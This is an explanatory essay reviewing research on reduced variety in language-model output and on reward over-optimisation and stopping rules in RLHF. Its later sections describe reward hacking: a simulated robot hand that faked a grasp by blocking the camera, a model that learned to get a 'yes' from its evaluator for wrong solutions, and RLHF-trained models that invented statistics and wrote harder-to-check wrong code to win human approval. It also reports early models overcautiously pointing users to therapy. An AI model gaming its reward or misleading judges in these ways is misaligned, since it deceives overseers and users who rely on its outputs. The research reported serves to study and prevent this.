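*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently increase or reduce variety, and that some models produce more variety than the human text they should match. Yun and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating a user's words from a model's reply make the output less varied, even at settings meant to make it more random.

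Switching to another company's model may not bring more variety either. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company returned an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' output as possible reasons, but companies disclose too little to check.

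### Why familiar text wins

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a perfect training method would reduce variety, because the human judgements used in training favour conventional text. They call this preference *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to believe what they can read easily.

A test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful. The effect appeared with each of the two base models used to measure how typical an answer was.

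The result supports typicality bias, but there is another possible explanation. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a clear answer may also be more predictable, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could come from a preference for good writing.

A simple model shows what the bias would do in training. Suppose the reward for an answer is its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Suppose also that training penalises departures from the base model with strength β. Among equally useful answers, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

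(base probability)^(1 + α/β).

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. In the bakery example, an exponent of 2 would turn the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 into about 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. Two owners would then get the same idea 74 per cent of the time, and finding a given rare idea would take 42 draws on average. The exponent of 2 is only illustrative, but it shows how a slight preference that only breaks ties can remove most of the variety.

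Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. The same bias may also make a conventional draft easier for the end user to accept, though Zhang and colleagues tested only the ratings used for training.

### Measuring variety

Anyone can count how often two people get the same one of four labelled slogans. Real drafts have no labels, so researchers need another way to decide whether two texts contain the same idea. Most use the *cosine similarity* of the texts' embeddings, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

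The number is easy to misread because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. Answers to unrelated requests had a typical similarity of 0.11, which made a score of 0.8 look extreme. But answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8.

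Some of the sameness remains after this correction. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting intended to increase variety, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Plots of embeddings can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues plotted responses to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two main regions, one for time as a river and one for time as a weaver. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that two dimensions captured at most 41 per cent of the variation in similar data from newer models. They also used a language model to label the metaphors in the original responses. The river appeared in 90 per cent of them and the weaver in only 3 per cent, alongside a long tail of rarer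 metaphors.

The long tail of rarer metaphors makes little difference to someone who stops at the first answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new responses from 15 models, and 617 of them offered a single metaphor. Of these, 85 per cent compared time to a river, so two people who each took one at random would both get a river 72 per cent of the time. The tail matters for remedies, because the models can produce other metaphors without retraining. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

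Measures based on words can show more variety after training even when variety of meaning has fallen. When Karouzos and colleagues asked for stories, the finished reasoning model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 for the base model, but variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

There is also no human comparison. People have called time a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also use that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

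Other studies do include human comparisons, and people's work is generally more varied. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared AI and human ideas for new student products and reanalysed data from three earlier studies. The AI ideas were less varied in every case, by amounts ranging from small to very large. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes a toy design experiment in which 94 per cent of AI-assisted ideas overlapped with others, compared with none of the ideas people produced alone. Dong and Yakura gave language models the backgrounds of their participants and asked for the same metaphors. The most varied results at normal settings had 75 per cent of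 the variety of the metaphors people wrote without AI.

### When sameness is harmless

Losing variety can be an improvement, because some of the variety in a base model's output consists of mistakes. A user who asks for the boiling point of water, for example, wants the same answer everyone else gets. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone to find how much of the loss came from removing errors. On the HumanEval programming exercises, less than a tenth of the lost variety came from correct programs becoming more alike, and the rest came from removing errors. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for 57 to 64 per cent of the loss in mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following detailed instructions, where many different answers can be correct.

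A lack of variety in a model's answers is harmless for many factual and technical requests, provided the common answer is right. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on questions designed to trigger popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate. A user who asks the same question three times and gets the same answer may take the agreement as confirmation, although all three answers come from one source and share its mistakes.

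Variety also makes it easier to recover from a rejection, because a judge who rejects a wrong program gains little if the next one is wrong in the same way. On the HumanEval programming exercises, the Olmo reasoning model solved 88 per cent on the first attempt and the other finished model solved 81 per cent. With 16 attempts, the reasoning model solved 96 per cent and the other model solved 98 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reasoning model repeating itself.

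The reply is much weaker for stories, product names and opinions on contested questions, though a single user may still lose nothing. A teacher who needs one good story for one class has no reason to care that other teachers received something similar. The people who lose are readers who see many such stories, competitors who need to differ, and anyone who hopes to combine ideas that nobody else has had.

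### Showing several ideas before approval

One remedy is to withhold the "accept" button until the user has seen several different ideas. The bakery example shows what this could achieve and what it depends on. In the table, the model is assumed to draw one idea at a time.

| How each owner chooses | Average draws | Two owners match |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first idea | 1 | 42% |
| Sees two different ideas and picks either at random | 3 | 31% |
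| Sees all four, with tastes evenly divided | 16 | 25% |
| Sees all four, and everyone has the same favourite | 16 | 100% |

Seeing just two ideas removes more than half of the excess over 25 per cent. But a full menu has a serious drawback, shown in the last row. If everyone shares the same taste, it makes results more alike than stopping at the first idea does, because chance no longer leads people to different ideas. Typicality bias suggests that tastes overlap to some extent. A varied set therefore works best where users have different needs, or where the system tells them which ideas are already common.

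A user can get varied responses from a single request instead of waiting for 16 separate draws. In *verbalized sampling*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for five responses at once and the probability of each. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, but a request for a range of jokes with probabilities leads the model to describe the range it learned from its training text. In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of ordinary requests. On the poem task, it preserved about two-thirds of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with a quarter for ordinary requests.

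People noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with thirty raters for each kind of text. Ratings rose from 1.83 with ordinary requests to 3.01 for jokes, and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems. Asking for a list of five jokes did almost as well, at 2.93. The effect on quality is less certain because another language model judged it, and smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce several responses.

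Longer lists again tire the person judging them. Novice musicians in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) reported decision fatigue when they faced many AI-generated options, and the study suggests that this may lead people to settle for an adequate one. A user who reads from the top and takes the first acceptable idea is still following the original rule, so if every list starts with the most common idea, longer lists add little variety to what users choose.

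A designer can avoid this by having the program generate several ideas and show the user one at random. In the bakery example, this would reduce matches to 25 per cent even if every owner accepted the first idea shown. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this in simulated conversations about giving to charity, and the simulated donations came closer to the range of real people's donations. The method relies on the ideas being about equally good, because users will see the weaker ones more often.

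Changing the request also increases variety, though perhaps less than the usual measures suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to avoid whatever metaphor most models would choose. All five raised the variety of the embeddings. With the two strongest, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Terwiesch and colleagues came close to human variety by combining ideas from several companies' models, assigning the models different personas, or generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100. These methods suit a company that can pay someone to sort the results, but not a person who wants one slogan quickly.

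Developers could also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data or reward novelty directly. Karouzos and colleagues recommend learning from more than one or two other models, and conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. But the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which restored no variety. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a better request can recover much of the lost variety. Changes to training would still have the advantage of reaching users who never think to ask for alternatives.

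Some designers make AI output harder to accept as it stands. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers output that was fragmented, delayed or ambiguous. Some found this liberating and used the fragments as prompts for their own ideas, while others found it only slowed them down. The study is too small to establish whether the final designs became more varied.

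Dong and Yakura's experiment supports a simpler change, which is to have people write down their own idea before the model helps. This kept the ideas varied without requiring anyone to read a long list. It was also the only arrangement with AI in which non-native speakers clearly contributed more variety than native speakers. But readers rated individual writers higher when the AI supplied the idea, so a writer who cares mainly about ratings has a reason to let the model go first.

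## Training a model on human preferences and deciding when to stop

A user ends a single search by accepting a draft, but a developer who trains a model on thousands of such judgements must also decide when to stop training. The score the model is trained to raise is a poor guide, because it often keeps rising after the model's real performance has started to fall.

### From comparisons to a reward model

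Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach AI systems tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify. People can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, for example, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. Scoring every attempt by hand was impractical because the robots needed many hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict people's choices and used it for most of the scoring, so people judged less than 1 per cent of what the systems did.

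In each comparison, a person watched two clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, called them equal or skipped the pair. The reward model gave clips A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the difference between the scores gave the probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores A and B equally, it gives a 50 per cent probability that the person will choose A. If A leads by 1, the probability is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, which is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. When A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so the loss is largest when the model gave a high probability to the option the person rejected. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent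 of the time, because people sometimes get even obvious comparisons wrong.

*Reinforcement learning* then makes the actions that earn high predicted scores more likely. Meanwhile, people keep comparing new clips, and the reward model learns from them. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

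Training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. Teaching a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward formula the researchers spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same steps to language models. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to write summaries that scored well.

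Developers often subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used

total reward = reward-model score − λ × KL.

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the old one's. It is the average, over the responses the new model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. If a model used to choose evenly among four slogans and now always gives the same one, that slogan has become four times as likely, and KL is log 4, or about 1.39.

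Anthropic set λ to 0.001, and KL usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. Under the preference formula, a difference of 0.1 changes a 50 per cent preference to only 52.5 per cent. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Because such a weak penalty does little to limit training, the decision about when to stop matters more.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

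One of OpenAI's simulated robots was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that the people judging the clips saw the scene from a single angle. They approved the apparent grasp because they could not see the gap between the hand and the object.

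These were false acceptances, but the judges had not been careless. For this kind of candidate, the true and false acceptance rates were probably close to each other, because a real grasp and a fake one produced almost the same picture. More comparisons from the same camera would only have taught the reward model the same mistake more thoroughly. (Whether training on approval also teaches language models to mislead people is a separate question, which needs its own experiment.)

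OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the same judges estimate depth, but somebody had to notice the trick first. In a simulation, a researcher can check the scene from another angle. Most of what language models write can't be checked in a comparable way, and it is much harder to track the gap between approval and success through a whole training run.

### How true reward rises and then falls

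Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the gap measurable by replacing the human judges with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) supplied the "true" preferences by labelling 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the true score given by the 6-billion-parameter model.

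The true score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. Researchers call this decline *over-optimisation*. If d is the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the true score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. Both constants vary with the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

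If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. KL is then 4, which corresponds to about 148 samples.

| Samples | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Sixteen samples give 90 per cent of the best possible score, and at 1,000 samples the score is only 5 per cent below the best. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies can therefore stop well before it with little loss in score.

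For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so small errors in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, the peak is at 2.7 if β is 0.5 and at 4.5 if β is 0.4. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so reaching the second peak should take about 65 per cent more steps. A developer who assumes β is 0.5 when it is really 0.4 stops too soon and loses 9 per cent of the best score. One who assumes 0.4 when it is really 0.5 trains too long and loses 18 per cent.

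Larger reward models and more comparisons raised true scores and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, though its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it ended progress sooner without improving the true score at any given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

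The simplest kinds of random error in the proxy would slow the gains but could not reverse them. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a correlation breaks down in unusual cases. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

But the "true" judge was itself a model, so these curves measure how far a small model's scores diverge from a large one's. They don't measure the difference between what raters choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with the robot hand. If the large model had scored the hand from the same camera view, its score would have risen with the proxy's, and the graph would have shown no peak.

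Later research has mostly kept this substitution. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 in place of the human judge, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

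### How more judgements move the stopping point

If a proxy's errors cause the decline, a better proxy should allow longer training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much longer. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with spread σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given request. They prove that after M comparisons, a model that has moved a distance K, measured in KL, can improve on its starting point by at most

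σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit applies because a model that has hardly moved can't strongly favour good responses. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), the comparisons provide no more information to guide the model, and moving it further may only exploit the proxy's errors.

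Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. Ten times as many comparisons allow K to rise by only 2.3. In best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, that increase corresponds to about ten times as many samples. Since p is unknown in practice, the formula is more useful for predicting how the stopping point should move than for locating it.

Aouad and colleagues trained small proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a much larger judge model with 70 billion parameters. The best true score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this relationship accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. The square root of log M rises by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in data. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests. The researchers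 leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the model's latest outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance into k such rounds adds βd × log k to the true score. Using two rounds instead of one therefore adds 0.69βd, but using four instead of three adds only 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations, where over-optimisation shrank from round to round but the improvements started to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, though it made optimisation less flexible.

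To test whether fresh comparisons help, Anthropic trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the original data and the other an even mixture of data from successively better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. But the final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74 per cent of the time on the original data and only 67 per cent on data from the newest models. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so judging becomes more difficult as the models improve.

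### A theorem about when to stop

Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they could see the true score. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that developers who see only the proxy can still calculate a safe stopping point, provided they know how far the proxy could differ from the true reward.

Their argument is geometric. Each way the system could behave can be pictured as a point in a field with straight fences. A point's position records how often the system takes each action in each situation, and the fences mark the limits of what is possible. (The real space usually has far more than two dimensions.) A reward is a compass direction, and behaviors further in that direction earn more of it. Suppose the proxy points east and the true reward points 45 degrees away from east.

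At first, the system walks east across open ground. This also increases the true reward, because the direction of the true reward is less than 90 degrees from east. When the system reaches a fence, the fastest way to gain more proxy reward is to follow it, for example at 50 degrees north of east. If the true reward points north-east, the path is only 5 degrees off, and the true reward keeps growing. If it points south-east, the path is 95 degrees off, and every further step reduces the true reward. Each new fence turns the path further from east, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

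The developer doesn't know which side of east the true reward lies on, but may know that it is at most θ degrees away. The safe policy is to stop when the path's turn away from east plus θ exceeds 90 degrees. The developer can detect this from the proxy alone, because the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path turns. The rule is to stop when that rate falls below sin θ times the rate on open ground.

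| Largest possible angle θ | Stop when the rate of gain falls below |
|---|---|
| 10° | 17% of the open-ground rate |
| 30° | 50% |
| 60° | 87% |
| 80° | 98% |

Up to this point, no true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen, but the next step would lower at least one. If the proxy's rate of gain falls steadily, as it does on the steepest path, the rule also stops at the point on the path with the highest guaranteed true reward.

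The stopping rule depends on θ being large enough. If the true reward lies further from the proxy than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a costly but reliable source such as expert judgement. People would then help to set the stopping rule in advance, without having to approve the final model. The researchers also sketch a procedure that consults the expert whenever the rule would end training, uses the answers to get a better proxy with a smaller θ, and then continues training. If θ shrinks towards zero, the procedure ends at the best behaviour for the true reward.

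A further result, a *regret bound*, limits how much true reward the stopped system can miss. If both rewards have length 1, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour is at most

(greatest distance across the field) − (distance moved) × cos θ.

Suppose the field is 10 units across, and the system stops after moving 6 units with θ = 30°. The shortfall is at most 10 − 5.2 = 4.8. If the system stops immediately, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing.

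Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and paths beside a cliff. They chose both rewards, so they could calculate the angle exactly. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 tests, the true reward reached a peak and then fell under ordinary optimisation. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also gave up some of the true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in randomly generated worlds, where the typical run lost almost nothing, to about 44 per cent beside the cliff. In the other four-fifths of tests, there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the true reward.

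### When the safe point comes too early

These losses support the objection that a rule this cautious may stop training too early to be useful. In a platform game, for example, the proxy might reward a character for moving right. Early in training, moving right also makes the character more likely to fall into the first pit. Training would therefore serve a designer with the strange goal of making the character fall, until the character learned to jump. A rule that protects every goal served by the first few steps of training would have to protect this one too, so it would end training before the first jump.

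A small enough θ excludes such perverse goals, but the developer then has to justify it. With θ at 80 degrees, the rule ends training at the first fence that turns the path by more than 10 degrees. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated rewards are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a developer with no evidence about the proxy could hardly train at all.

Evidence about θ usually comes from behaviour that people have already seen, and a proxy that is accurate for that behaviour can fail for other behaviour. When the robot was still fumbling, people may have judged correctly in nearly every clip whether it had grasped the object. An estimate of θ from those clips would have been far too small once the hand moved in front of the camera, and the guarantee would no longer have applied. The developer can allow for such surprises by using a large θ and stopping early, or assume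 they won't happen and train for longer without real protection.

Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential, since the method can earn less true reward than ordinary training. It is also hard to apply to large systems, because it requires an estimate of how often the system takes each action in each situation. For language models, the theorem is therefore mostly useful for explaining why declines happen and what a developer would need to know to rule them out.

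### Checking saved versions of the model

Developers often judge the model directly. They save copies, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training, compare them and release the best. Approval then works as a stopping rule, since training can end when judges no longer prefer the newer checkpoint to the older one.

Anthropic's researchers asked crowdworkers to compare checkpoints in this way. Training improved the models significantly, but by less than the reward model predicted. People can therefore detect when a reward model's score is too high, provided they can see what is wrong with the responses.

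Checkpoints near the peak are hard to tell apart because they are almost equally good. If people prefer the newer one 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish that preference from a tie with reasonable confidence. At 52 per cent, it takes about 2,500. Where the peak is broad, choosing a checkpoint slightly to one side of it makes little difference to quality.

A cheaper method uses one reward model for training and another for stopping. Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It used one to train the language model and kept the other for checking. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-back model gave lower scores, a sign that training had begun to exploit the first one's errors. A developer could stop when the held-back score levels off.

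This works only if the developer keeps the second score out of the training reward, as with the alignment test in MacDermott's example. If the developer uses the score only to choose among 30 checkpoints, the reasoning of Dwork and colleagues implies that the risk of being misled is multiplied by at most 30.

Anthropic's researchers warn that both reward models may still fail in the same way. Crowdworkers with the same habits labelled both halves of the data. With the robot hand, clips from the same camera would have fooled both models.

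A single score can also hide that different abilities peak at different times. Some of Anthropic's early models responded to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Separate scores later suggested that training had gone too far on harmlessness but not far enough on helpfulness. No checkpoint could have been right for both, so the researchers added more requests for help to the training mixture.

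Checkpoint selection remains common, though models now do much of the judging. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open language model trained with an existing reward model and no new human labels. Its developers tracked a reward-model score on separate prompts every five steps and released the version from iteration 29. Testing on separate prompts can show whether an improvement carries over to new requests, but not whether the reward model is wrong about both sets of prompts.

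### What recent experiments found

The gap between the training score and an outside check can grow large. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models using *rubrics*, checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising, to 72 per cent. The steps from 240 to 600 used computing time and made the model worse. On science questions, the outside score fell by 22 points from its peak.

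Stopping at the right moment would have avoided both declines. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that decision in *EvalStop*, which simulated a cloud service that halts training runs when outside test results show that the reward has become misleading. The service caught 99 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either wrongly flagged 65 per cent of healthy runs or missed more than half of the bad ones. Real runs may be harder to classify than simulated ones.

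*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a small Llama model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model did better than one trained with a KL penalty. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping. One possible reason is that a penalty restricts the model from the first step, even while the proxy is still reliable, whereas a detector stops training only when it finds reward hacking.

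Stopping early does not fix a flawed evaluator, however. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model earned reward when an evaluator model answered "yes" to questions such as whether its solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training the model learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Stopping when accuracy peaked on a separate test avoided the collapse but left the evaluator as easy to fool as before. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse.

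The right remedy depends on the cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. It could earn points individually for searching, adding citations and using the right format. Its share of exactly correct answers on a separate set of questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, while its reward stayed at about 0.50. Doubling the permitted length of its answers did not help, because the model could still earn reward for research that looked good, whether or not the answer was right.

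In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) corrected the reward during training. Periodically, a language model read recent outputs, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually made results worse on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue longer and produced better models. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, which suggests that longer training had kept producing new ones. A one-off correction would have missed these, just as a model trained on comparisons collected only at the start failed to learn the whole game of Pong.

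## An experiment on whether training for approval teaches models to mislead

When people's ratings of a model rise during training, the model may have become better at its task or only better at seeming to do it well. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a process that selects for what looks good removes only the problems a judge can see. The judge stops looking once those are gone, even though hidden problems remain.

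Suppose a draft contract contains ten mistakes, and the client would notice six of them. If the lawyer redrafts it until the client is content, the other four remain, but they are no harder to find than before. Training a model for approval could do more damage because, as in MacDermott's example, disguising a mistake may be easier than correcting it. Some of the six would then be hidden instead of fixed. To detect this, an experiment has to look at questions the model gets wrong both before and after training, and check whether people catch fewer of the later mistakes.

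### The reading and programming tasks

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, whose passages are around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult exercises with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its exercise's tests.

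The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the judges themselves.

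Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The judges evaluated outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

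| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last column is the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60 per cent on both tasks.

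The first row shows an even worse result. The original reading model was right about half the time, and RLHF hardly changed that. If a model is right half the time and its judges are wrong on more than half of its answers, they must be approving wrong answers more often than right ones, so an approved answer is less likely to be right than a rejected one.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The judges didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and false acceptances rose much less, so the flaws in the reward mattered more than reinforcement learning itself.

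### How the trained models won approval

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsense. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

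After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to check. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests but failed the first test the judge wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests but passed every test the judge wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

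Wen and colleagues then tried to catch wrong programs with a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Success at detecting deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch misleading outputs that nobody intended.

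### Missing text in the training data

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. On the reading task, the reward models scored arguments about a passage they were not given, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true.

The language model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 86 per cent of the openings in one set and 89 per cent in the other did not. Without that information, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly more often, but it can guess and learn to defend its guesses.

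The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, as in the paper. They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. The reward rose again, but this time accuracy also rose, from about 49 to 72 per cent.

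Another run kept the newer model and the new instructions but again removed most of the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell. The full passages therefore account for most of the improvement, while the newer model, the new instructions or both stopped the decline.

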